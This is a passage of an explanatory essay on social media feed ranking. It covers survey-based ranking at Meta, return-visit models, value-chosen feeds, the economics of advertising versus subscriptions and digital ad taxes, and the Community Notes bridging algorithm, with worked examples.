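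In November 2020, Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in The New York Times that a Facebook team had acted on users' survey answers by training a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moving those posts down the feed. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker demotion, which left more of the objectionable posts in place but did not reduce visits, and Facebook adopted that version.

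The company had a working survey signal but lowered its weight until the signal no longer reduced visits. Advertisers were still paying for attention, so the survey could influence the feed only as far as it didn't hurt the advertising business.

### Losing use now and gaining it later

Facebook may have misjudged its own interests. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which a better feed reduced use at first and raised it later. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or like tabloids. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group with the old ranking. Facebook ran the experiment in reverse, removing some quality measures, such as penalties for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active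 than everyone else.

One explanation is that people take time to notice what a feed is like. A clickbait headline gets a click today, and the disappointment affects whether the user opens the app next month. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature based on experiments that last one or two weeks. A test of that length would probably have made YouTube's change look like a loss.

However, both companies used item-quality scores that were the same for every viewer, and neither case involved a survey. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention (whether users keep coming back), but some of their other surveys were not. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention.

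Meta has since published results from an experiment with more than 10 million people. The model of users' interests raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.84%, while total engagement rose by 5.2%. This result is much better than the one in 2020, but the survey question was also less demanding. A user who can't stop reading about celebrity quarrels could truthfully say that a post about another one matches her interests, even if she would rather not see it.

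Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, used almost 200,000 answers from 18 countries to compare how well three survey questions at Meta helped predict whether a user came back the next day. A model using only behaviour and background data was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer to the "worth your time" question didn't change its accuracy, and adding the answer to the question about interests raised it only to 78.2%. Adding the answer to how likely the user was to return for more posts like this one raised it to 83.0%.

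The survey question that best predicts visits asks people to forecast their own behaviour. Someone could answer "very likely" and wish it were otherwise. A company that selects questions by how well they predict visits will tend to drop those that ask for a judgment in favour of those that ask for a forecast. The profit motive can therefore shape a survey before anyone decides how much weight its answers get in the ranking.

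When Meta used this question in ranking, the feed seemed to improve. The company boosted videos whose predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 0.76, demoted those below 0.38 and left the rest alone. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by only 0.03%, but clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6% and reports of offensive or unwanted content also declined. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks of data can't show whether users benefit in the longer run.

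Broader surveys do little to fill this gap, because ranking changes typically move measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a large change meant to promote meaningful social interaction. Their general well-being was no different from that of people who had gone without the change for six months.

### Inferring value from return visits

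Return visits might reveal what people endorse without a survey, if one could separate out the visits driven by impulse. *System-2 Recommenders*, by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, proposes using the timing of return visits to do this. It extends the model of Kleinberg and colleagues by assuming that moreish content brings people back soon and then stops having an effect, while useful content has a weaker effect that lasts longer.

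The rate at which a user opens the app at a given moment is then a base rate plus a contribution from each past visit. If s is the number of days since that visit, it contributes:

a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here a₁ is the number of further visits that a session triggers through impulse, and a₂ is the number it triggers through usefulness. β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which these effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂. Suppose that β₁ is 2 per day and β₂ is 0.1 per day. An evening of gossip with an a₁ of 0.4 and an evening of cookery lessons with an a₂ of 0.4 each lead to 0.4 extra visits on average, but at different times. The gossip leads to 0.35 visits within a day and almost none after a week, while the lessons lead to 0.04 visits within a day and 0.20 after a week. Given enough history, an algorithm can use the timing of visits to estimate how strongly each kind of content triggers a particular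 user's impulsive visits and how useful it is to them, then rank by usefulness alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible under their assumptions, and they recovered the right values from artificial data. They did not test the method on real users, and they left long-term addiction out of the model. That omission is serious because Allcott and colleagues found in their bonus experiment that a change in social media use still affected use weeks later. The algorithm would count such a slow-fading habit as usefulness, along with visits from students who return to TikTok only because their classmates are there. If the model is roughly right, next-day return is also a doubtful measure of value, because impulse has the most influence then.

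### When users get the posts they ask for

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues simulated a feed for a platform that knows exactly which posts people want and ranks by that alone. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had picked for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

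Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. The algorithm's selection was angrier and more partisan, and it left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so for political content, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

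The researchers built a third feed for each person from the same 20 or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if she didn't, and 0 if she was indifferent. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed, with ties broken at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and contained less hostility between political camps. Almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents, including their attacks on her side. Attacks on her opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

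Many people apparently endorse seeing the other side insulted, or at least don't object to it. Better surveys of what each user wants for herself won't fix this, because the harm falls on other people. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. Other researchers have re-ranked live feeds to reduce hostility directly.

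The third feed was a simulation that nobody used. It drew on a small pool of tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The feed also relied on people's actual survey answers. A platform using predictions with a correlation of 0.2 would change its current feed less, so both the good and the bad effects would be smaller.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found less reason to worry about one-sided feeds. They studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react naturally. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content belonged in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable news sources but did not engage with them more. In interviews,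 participants arranged 15 posts into a feed for a fictional young person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. They put reliable sources near the top, and their feeds were about as politically mixed as a feed ranked by engagement.

Participants in the two studies had different tasks. Twitter users rated tweets for their own feeds, while the young adults designed a feed for somebody else in front of an interviewer, which invites people to state their principles. Kim and colleagues also supplied a deliberately balanced set of posts, and they interviewed only people who had engaged with low-quality news and then given that kind of content one coin or none. The young adults' answers may therefore be idealised. A person can sincerely think that an ideal feed contains fact-checks and opposing views and still find such a feed dull. To find out whether she endorses it, researchers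 would have to give it to her for a few months and see whether she wanted to keep it.

### Ranking by chosen values

Users could say which values they want their feed to reflect, instead of judging posts one at a time. X's current feed appears to do badly by this standard. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts they followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15), and the mismatch was considerably worse for Democrats than for Republicans.

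Some kinds of engagement seem to be better evidence of users' values than others. Users' likes and reposts agreed with their stated values, but their replies did so much less, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not shown that this weighting causes the mismatch between the feed and users' values, but if it does, X could reduce the mismatch by giving replies less weight, without surveying users.

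In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that lets users choose the values used to score posts. The user picks values from a library of 78 and gives each a weight between −1 and 1. A language model then rates every post 0, 1 or 2 for how strongly it expresses each chosen value, and the extension multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results. If she sets "Wisdom" to 1 and "Spam, Reposts, Bots" to −0.5, a thoughtful essay rated 2 for wisdom and 0 for spam scores 2. A proverb from a bot, rated 1 for wisdom and 2 for spam, scores 0.

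In an experiment, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes, 44 of them with the full library and the rest with shorter lists. Of those with the full library, 72% raised "Knowledge, informativeness" and 43% lowered spam. In separate interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library to a single list. People can evidently use such a tool and like having it. But ten minutes of adjusting sliders shows what they aspire to read, and is little evidence of whether they would keep the settings.

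Ranking posts by the values people want their feeds to reflect produces an order almost unrelated to X's. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, using a set of 19 values. The similarity between the value-ranked order and X's averaged 0.06, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Participants could tell which feed followed their values, but this became harder as they set more values.

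### The controls people already have

Most users have simpler tools. X lets them mute words, and both X and Instagram offer a chronological feed. On Bluesky, a smaller network, users can subscribe to feeds that other people designed. Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to its short videos in October 2025 (Tubefilter, *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels*, 2025).

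The available figures on how many people use feed controls are a few years old and mostly low. At the 2024 workshop, most platforms said that only a few percent of users actively used controls other than following accounts. In 2022, between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Some people don't know which controls they have. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), 44% had never heard of the site's "Not interested" button. Among those who had, 83% had used it to remove recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5. Nearly half of all participants had therefore used the button, a much larger share than the platforms reported, probably because far more people have ever pressed a button than use it regularly.

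Low use is therefore weak evidence that people are content with their feeds. When Meta let users hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. At least one of these figures must reflect inertia more than preference. A company that wants few people to use a control can leave it off by default and put it deep in a menu.

A rarely used button can improve the feed even for people who never press it. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict when a user would click the X in the corner of a post to dismiss it, and ranked posts partly by those predictions. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. But people also block and report posts to bury opinions they dislike, so some platforms cap the influence of these signals or give less weight to users who seem to be abusing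 them.

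## Advertising or subscription on social platforms

Facebook demoted objectionable posts less strongly to protect visits, which its advertising income depends on. One proposed remedy is to charge users instead. A company that charges a monthly fee earns as much from a short visit as from a long one, and it needs users to think the service is worth renewing. Advertising has dominated social media since the 1990s, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) note in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* that it still brings in more than 97% of Meta's revenue. Companies that sell AI assistants now face the same choice between advertising and subscriptions.

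Advertising could harm users by wasting their time, by leading them to buy things they would not buy if they knew better, or by giving the company a reason to make its feed hard to leave so that it can show more ads. Economists have studied the wasted time and the bad purchases much more closely than the effect on the feed.

### Ads that promise too much

Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, make a theoretical case for subscriptions based on the gap between what people believe about a product and what it does. In their model, a platform mixes entertainment with ads for a single product, which suits some users and not others. Seeing the ad gives a user a hint about whether the product suits her, but a well-targeted ad can make it look promising even when she won't like it. Sophisticated users know how often this happens,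 while naive users underestimate it, perhaps because they don't realise how closely the ad is tailored to them.

Suppose 1,000 people see an ad for a product that suits 600 of them. The ad looks promising to 300 of the people the product suits and to 100 of the others. A sophisticated user who finds the ad promising concludes that the product has a 75% chance of suiting her. A naive user, who thinks false positives never happen, is certain that it will. When the ad looks unpromising, the true chance is 50%, but the naive user puts it at 43%, a smaller error in the other direction. On average, sophisticated users estimate the chance at 60%, which is correct, and naive users estimate it at about 66%.

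Sophisticated users who find the ad promising buy more than they otherwise would, and those who find it unpromising buy less. Under the model's assumptions about demand, these changes cancel out, so the advertiser's overall gain in sales comes entirely from naive users.

The advertiser then raises its price. Say that each person buys a number of units equal to ten times her estimated chance minus the price in dollars, and that a unit costs $1 to make. Without ads, the most profitable price is $3.50. If half the population is naive, and all the naive users see the ad while the sophisticated ones do not, the best price rises to $3.64. The value each person gets from the product, after paying for it, changes as follows:

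| | No ads | Ads to naive users |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $3.50 | $3.64 |
| Sophisticated user's average gain | $3.13 | $2.78 |
| Naive user's average gain | $3.13 | $2.13 |

Naive users lose mainly because some of them buy a lot of a product that doesn't suit them. Their mistake also imposes an externality on everyone else who buys the product by raising its price, so sophisticated users lose even though they have never seen the ad.

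The platform also chooses the ad load, the share of what a user sees that is advertising. Naive users think the ads are more informative than they are, so they tolerate more of them. If false positives are common enough, the platform profits most by raising the ad load until naive users are only just willing to stay. Sophisticated users would rather leave than see so many ads, but the platform can sell them an ad-free subscription. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that both groups are then worse off than if the platform did not exist.

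In this model, adding a paid plan can make matters worse. A platform that has to choose between advertising and subscription loses the sophisticated users if it chooses advertising, which gives it a reason to charge everyone a fee. If it can offer both plans, it can keep the sophisticated users and still show many ads to the naive ones. The platform is a monopolist, and it sets its fee so high that subscribers are no better off than they would be without the platform. The ideal platform would still show some ads, because an ad that a user interprets correctly helps her choose.

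Some real ads do mislead people. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram that generated billions of impressions in the European Union. Many of the ads used fake or manipulated footage of public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. Meta can contest this preliminary finding. Fraud is also an extreme example, and the model depends on how many people are too optimistic about ordinary ads for shoes or face cream, which the finding doesn't show.

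### Why competition does not cure it

Competition normally protects buyers who know little, because sellers undercut one another, but in the model ads weaken this protection. Suppose two companies sell identical products that cost $1 to make. Without ads, they would undercut each other until both charged $1. Now suppose a naive user sees a promising ad for the first product and none for the second. She is certain that the first will suit her and thinks the second has a 60% chance of doing so. On the figures above, she would pay up to $5 for the first even if the second sold for $1. That is more than the $3.50 a monopolist would charge without ads, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that advertising can push prices above the monopoly level.

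If two competing platforms offer equally good entertainment, they undercut each other's subscription fees to zero, which leaves advertising as the only source of profit. They also compete to offer lighter ad loads, which helps somewhat. But naive users overestimate how useful the ads are, so a platform gains less by cutting its ad load than it would if they judged the ads correctly. Competition gives neither platform a reason to make each ad less misleading.

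In one extension of the model, a naive user becomes sophisticated after buying something that looked good in an ad and turned out to be useless. Heavy advertising then reduces the number of naive users, which gives the platform more reason to limit it. Acemoglu and colleagues think new users arrive fast enough for the main results to hold, since most people who try an app stop using it within a month. This assumption fits mobile games better than it fits Facebook, where many people have had accounts for over a decade.

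### Taxing digital ads

A tax on advertising revenue helps in this model if it makes subscriptions more profitable than ads. Suppose a platform could earn $10 a month from each user through ads or $6 through subscriptions. A 10% tax would leave it with $9 from ads, so it would keep showing them. Only a tax above 40% would make it switch. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a flat tax improves welfare when the rate is high enough. A government could do better by taxing only the ad load above a chosen level and subsidising both the platform and the advertiser, because this would preserve some useful ads. But it would have to monitor how many ads each user sees and pay companies it was trying to restrain.

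The economists Acemoglu and Johnson had already proposed a rate of this size in 2024. *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* calls for a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, mainly to change how platforms make money and only secondarily to raise revenue. The economist Paul Romer had earlier suggested exempting the first $5 billion and taxing larger amounts at rising rates, which would encourage the biggest companies to break up. Acemoglu and Johnson think breaking them up would achieve little, because Facebook and Instagram would have the same reasons to promote outrage as separate companies if they still relied on ads.

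Governments have adopted much lower rates, and even these have met strong resistance. Maryland passed the first American state tax on digital advertising in 2021, with rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's global revenue, and expected it to raise about $250 million a year for schools. ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026) reports that the state's tax court struck down the tax in August 2026 and ordered refunds to Apple, Google and Peacock TV. The court held that the tax violated the Constitution and a federal law against taxing online commerce when similar offline services go untaxed, and it saw little difference between a digital ad and a billboard. State legislative leaders disagree with the ruling and expect the case to continue.

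More than a dozen countries have digital services taxes, which typically cover only the largest technology companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). In June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax on American companies. Most of these taxes take a single-digit percentage of revenue and are meant to raise money. In the example above, a platform paying Maryland's top rate would still earn 50% more from ads than from subscriptions. No government has yet imposed a tax high enough to test the theory.

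Under a high tax, some people would also lose a service they now get free, because they can't afford the subscription. The model leaves this out by assuming that everyone can afford it.

### Hiding the ads on Facebook

If ads were a serious drain on users' attention, people should use Facebook much more, or value it more highly, when the ads disappear. To test this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users in 2024 and had them install a browser extension, which recorded six weeks of normal use. The researchers then randomly divided the users into groups. The extension hid nearly all the ads for one group, and replaced many of another group's ads with ads chosen for other people. Each of these groups had its own comparison group, and the changes stayed in place for about 19 weeks.

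Before the changes, about one item in eight in the average user's feed was an ad. The share varied widely, and about two-thirds of the daily variation came from lasting differences between users. Older people tended to see more ads, while people with many friends and those the researchers predicted would be most sensitive to ads saw fewer. This pattern is consistent with a company adjusting the number of ads for each user, showing fewer to people who might leave or whose departure would make the site duller for others.

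Hiding the ads cut the ad load by 82%, but time on Facebook rose by only 6%, or about 40 seconds a day. The increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis. It was significant, though still small, in other analyses that reduced the influence of a few very heavy users. People did not ask for significantly more money to give up Facebook for four weeks, which suggests that they didn't value the ad-free version much more.

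Poorly targeted ads had a larger effect. Users who saw ads meant for other people clicked on far fewer ads. Their time on Facebook did not clearly change in the first six weeks, but fell by 13% over the full 19 weeks. The researchers suggest that people gradually notice that the ads are less relevant. So at least some users seem to benefit from well-targeted ads, or believe they do. Acemoglu and colleagues' naive users would react the same way, because they too enjoy ads that seem made for them.

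Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then simulated a Facebook that charged a fee and showed no ads. Its profits were about the same as under advertising, but users were worse off because a fee put off many more people than ads did. In a simulation that offered both versions, about 17% of users chose to pay and the overall results barely changed. They conclude that advertising is a relatively efficient way to fund a platform, "holding constant the quality of content".

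The experimental results make the simulated loss to users almost inevitable. If removing the ads adds little to what people think Facebook is worth, and the service is otherwise the same, users who pay a fee get little in return. The comparison of profits is less reliable. No one in the experiment had to pay for Facebook, so the researchers estimated what people would pay by multiplying the amount they would accept to leave by 0.05, a figure based on an earlier study. By this estimate, someone who wanted $40 to give up Facebook would pay $2 to keep it. A larger multiplier would have made subscriptions look more profitable. Figures like the $40 are also questionable, because the student experiments showed that they partly reflect a fear of being the only one to leave.

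### Nine years without ads

A much larger experiment had a similar result. Since 2013, Facebook has shown no ads in the main feed to a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) compared these users with users who saw ads, in a sample of 53,083, and found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook.

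The survey took place in 13 countries in 2022. The researchers offered each participant a random amount between $5 and $100 to deactivate her account for a month, and told participants that some of the offers were real. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that the median user would need $31.95 to deactivate an account without ads and $31.04 to deactivate one with ads. The sample was large enough that they would probably have detected a difference of $3.18 or more.

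Ads reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 9.4%, but users without ads didn't value the site detectably more. This is another reason not to treat time spent as a measure of value.

Meta had a large part in this study. Four of the seven researchers were Meta employees with a financial interest in the company, a fifth had worked there during the research, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from Meta. The company also ran the survey and supplied the data. The study would have been difficult to do without Meta, because only Facebook can remove ads from the phones of randomly chosen users for nine years. The result is probably sound, because the researchers publicly registered the 2022 survey and the independent browser experiment supports the same conclusion. Meta's role matters more for the choice of research question.

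The sample may also be biased, because the users most irritated by ads may already have left Facebook. The researchers found little sign of this. The median participant in each group had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, and people in the group with ads had, if anything, been there slightly longer.

### What the experiments left in place

Both experiments compared Facebook with an otherwise identical version without ads. The browser extension hid ads only after Facebook had selected them, and Facebook kept supplying them at the same rate. In the nine-year experiment, the company knew which users saw no ads, but they were one in 200, so it had little reason to design a separate feed for them. Both groups scrolled through posts that other users had written to attract attention and that an ad-funded company had ranked to hold it.

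The results therefore suggest that ads don't bother people very much at roughly the present ad load. They don't show what kind of feed Facebook would build if it were funded by subscriptions. To find that out, researchers would have to change how a whole platform earns its money, or at least compare two similar platforms that earn it differently.

The experiments also can't rule out the harm that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. The price of face cream doesn't change when one user in 200 stops seeing ads for it. Naive users also think the ads are helping them, so their valuation of Facebook would not reveal the harm. Acemoglu and colleagues take the nine-year experiment as a sign that the main harms of advertising come from its effects on the wider market.

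Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the effect of removing a single user's ads. But they expect some of the wider effects to favour advertising, since ads help new companies find customers. They cite a 2024 study by Deisenroth and others, which found that product prices in the United States rose when digital advertising became less effective. Acemoglu and colleagues' model would predict the opposite. Deisenroth works for Meta, but the finding is evidence from real markets, and no comparable measurement supports the model's prediction. It seems reasonable to regard higher product prices as a possible but undemonstrated effect of advertising.

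The effect on the feed is better supported, though not by these experiments. The stronger demotion caused people to visit Facebook less. A company with subscription income would have had less to lose from that drop, as long as people kept paying.

A platform funded by subscriptions might still try to keep people coming back, because subscribers who rarely open an app are more likely to cancel. Netflix played the next episode automatically for years before it sold any advertising. Charging a fee instead of selling advertising removes the company's direct reward for every extra minute, but the company still doesn't know which minutes people were glad to have spent, which is the measurement problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

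### Paying for what one no longer uses

Research on subscriptions in other markets suggests that many people keep paying for services they no longer want, but the argument for subscriptions assumes that people who keep paying still want the service.

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006). Members on a monthly contract paid a fee of more than $70 and visited about 4.3 times a month. They paid over $17 a visit, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. On average, they paid about $600 more over their membership than they needed to.

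Gym members on monthly contracts seem to have been naive in the economists' sense, overestimating both how much they would exercise and how promptly they would cancel when they stopped. When DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed gym users, people expected to go more than twice as often as members actually went. Monthly members also kept paying for more than two months, on average, between their last visit and cancelling. These findings count against defending the monthly contract as a way to encourage oneself to exercise by making each extra visit free.

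Sellers can profit more from customers' forgetting than from their overconfidence. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used data from a payment card network to study ten popular subscription services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, her automatic payments can fail until she gives the seller the new details, so she has to decide whether she still wants the service. Cancellations jumped in the months when cards were replaced. Some people may have let a service lapse because updating their details was a nuisance, but many had apparently been paying for something they no longer wanted. Einav and colleagues estimate that inattention raised the sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

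An example shows how the figure can get so large. Suppose a woman pays $10 a month for a service and enjoys it for six months. If she cancelled as soon as she lost interest, she would pay $60. But if she has only a one in ten chance of noticing each charge after that, she will make nine more payments on average. The seller then receives $150 instead of $60, an increase of 150%, and the extra $90 comes from months in which she got nothing from the service.

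Continued payment, the subscription company's measure of success, can therefore mislead much as engagement does. A seller can raise it by improving the service, but also by hiding the cancel button, offering a free trial that turns into a paid plan, or continuing to bill inactive customers. A forgotten subscription costs money but takes no time or attention, and the harm is easier to repair. A company can stop billing people who no longer use the service, as Netflix said in 2020 that it would do for long-inactive accounts unless their owners asked to stay. A government can require companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted such a rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025.

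A subscription platform that bills only active users must keep them active, which brings back some of advertising's incentive to make the feed hard to leave. If it bills every subscriber instead, it can profit from people who have lost interest. Asking users to confirm their subscription once a year might avoid both problems, because they would make the decision when they aren't scrolling.

### Meta's paid tier in Europe

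In November 2023, Meta began asking users in the European Union either to consent to personalised ads on Facebook and Instagram or to pay for a version without ads. The ad-free version cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone. This arrangement, which critics call "pay or consent", is the largest real example of a social platform letting users choose between advertising and a subscription.

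Meta introduced the paid tier in response to privacy law, as an alternative for users who refuse to let it process their data for personalised ads. The EU's Court of Justice had said earlier that year that such users must be offered an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Meta did not say that the tier was meant to improve the feed.

Fewer than 1% of users had subscribed, according to testimony in the US government's antitrust case against Meta in 2025. That is far below the 17% in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' simulation. The simulated users were American and faced a different price, but the gap suggests that people are even more reluctant to pay than the researchers assumed.

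Europeans probably prefer ads to fees at these prices, as revealed preference would suggest, but the prices were high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Facebook earned an average of $5.12 a month per European user in early 2022, about half of what Meta later charged. The comparison isn't exact, because the fee also covered Instagram and the average includes people who seldom visit. Still, a company that prefers to keep its advertising business can set the fee high enough that few will pay it. Users also had to enter payment details to avoid ads but could accept them with one click.

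So few people subscribe that the paid tier has not separated sophisticated users from naive ones in the way Acemoglu and colleagues feared. It has also barely changed the company's incentives, because nearly all its European income still comes from ads.

The European Commission objected that Meta offered no third option. The Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on the largest platforms, requires Meta to offer a less personalised but otherwise equivalent service to people who refuse to let it combine their personal data. The Commission reached a preliminary finding against Meta in July 2024. That November, Meta cut the subscription price by about 40%, to €5.99 on the web and €7.99 on a phone, and added a free version with less personalised ads, some of which users could not skip for a few seconds.

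In April 2025, the Commission ruled that Meta's original choice between paying and consenting had broken the law, and fined the company €200 million. The ruling covered March 2024, when Meta's obligations took effect, to the changes in November. Meta contested the ruling. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to offer EU users a new choice from January 2026. They could share all their data and see fully personalised ads, or share less and see less personalised ads.

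These decisions concern consent to the use of data, so they are only indirectly relevant to whether people endorse the time they spend on the platforms. The free version with less personalised ads might even make the service worse for some users, if they react like the Americans who saw ads meant for other people.

In July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding under another law, the Digital Services Act, that the design of Facebook and Instagram encourages addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations among the features at issue. People who pay for the ad-free tier also get these features.

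## Community Notes and ranking by agreement across opposing groups

Replacing advertising with a subscription doesn't help people harmed by what subscribers enjoy. Someone might happily renew her subscription to a feed that insults her political opponents all day. Such attacks appeared even in the feeds Milli and colleagues built from what users said they wanted. Bridging-based ranking is meant to reduce this externality by favouring items that appeal to people who usually disagree.

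Ovadya's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022) argued for using the idea on large platforms. A Harvard Ash Center policy brief on the report, published under the same title, explains the incentive behind it. Attention brings money and power, so a platform's ranking rule affects which politicians, journalists and entertainers succeed. When a feed ranks posts by engagement, an author can gain reach by enraging her own side, whereas under bridging she gains it by writing something that some of her usual opponents also like. If authors respond to this incentive, bridging will change what people write as well as the order in which posts appear.

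Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call the most promising signal "diverse approval", meaning approval from people in opposing groups. Majority support isn't enough, because a majority can come entirely from one side. People don't have to agree on the issue, since a conservative can find a progressive's post fair without being persuaded by it. Ranking by diverse approval also differs from simply showing people more posts from their opponents, which some research suggests can worsen relations.

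Diverse approval has weaknesses. Puppy videos win it easily but do nothing for political debate. People on the left and right may also share a prejudice against a minority, and a post expressing it would count as bridging. Clyde (2022) criticised an early version of the proposal in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that destructive conflict may sometimes drive social change. They also expect ranking more by bridging to cost the platform, at least in the short run, because it means ranking less by engagement. A monopoly could bear that cost more easily than a company competing for attention.

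Researchers have since tried bridging on whole feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but its largest use so far is in Community Notes, a feature of X that has the narrower task of deciding which corrections to display under misleading posts.

### How the algorithm scores a note

Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". An organised group could get a note past that threshold by rating it in large numbers, and a note that pleased the larger political camp had an advantage over one that both camps found fair.

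Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that replaced this vote. It counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, with "somewhat helpful" now worth 0.5, and predicts the rating that a particular person will give a particular note:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the global mean, which reflects how favourable ratings are in general.
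- i_u is the rater's intercept, or how lenient she is compared with other raters.
- i_n is the note's intercept, or how helpful people find it once the other terms have accounted for leniency and viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the rater's factor and the note's factor, which place both of them on a single line. If they are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers the rating.

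The algorithm adjusts all these numbers, a little at a time, until the predicted ratings are as close as possible to the real ones. It isn't given data on who is a Democrat or a Republican, but people who rate notes alike end up with similar factors. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that on X, the line typically corresponds to political orientation.

The method comes from film recommender systems, which use the whole formula to predict what each viewer will like. Community Notes uses the factors to account for partisan taste, then scores each note by its intercept alone. X shows a note to every user if its intercept reaches 0.40, classes it as unhelpful at −0.08 or below, and labels it "Needs More Ratings" in between. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same thresholds.

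### Why partisan support doesn't count for much

Suppose that 90% of raters on one political side find note A helpful, but only 10% on the other side do. Note B seems helpful to 60% of each side. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the first side's raters all have a factor of 1 and the second side's a factor of −1, and set the global mean and everyone's leniency to zero. Note A's two numbers then have to satisfy:

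i_n + f_n = 0.9 and i_n − f_n = 0.1

The solution is an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0.4. For note B, both sums equal 0.6, so the intercept is 0.6 and the factor is zero. If 80% of the raters happen to be on the first side, a plain vote and the algorithm disagree about which note is better:

| | Plain vote | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 74% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 60% | 0 | 0.6 |

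Having more raters on the first side helps note A in the plain vote but doesn't affect its intercept. Gaining approval on one side doesn't raise the intercept either if the note loses as much on the other. If A's approval went to 100% on the first side and 0% on the second, its factor would rise to 0.5 but its intercept would not change. If the author instead softened the wording, and approval fell to 80% on her own side but rose to 50% on the other, the intercept would rise to 0.65, ahead of note B.

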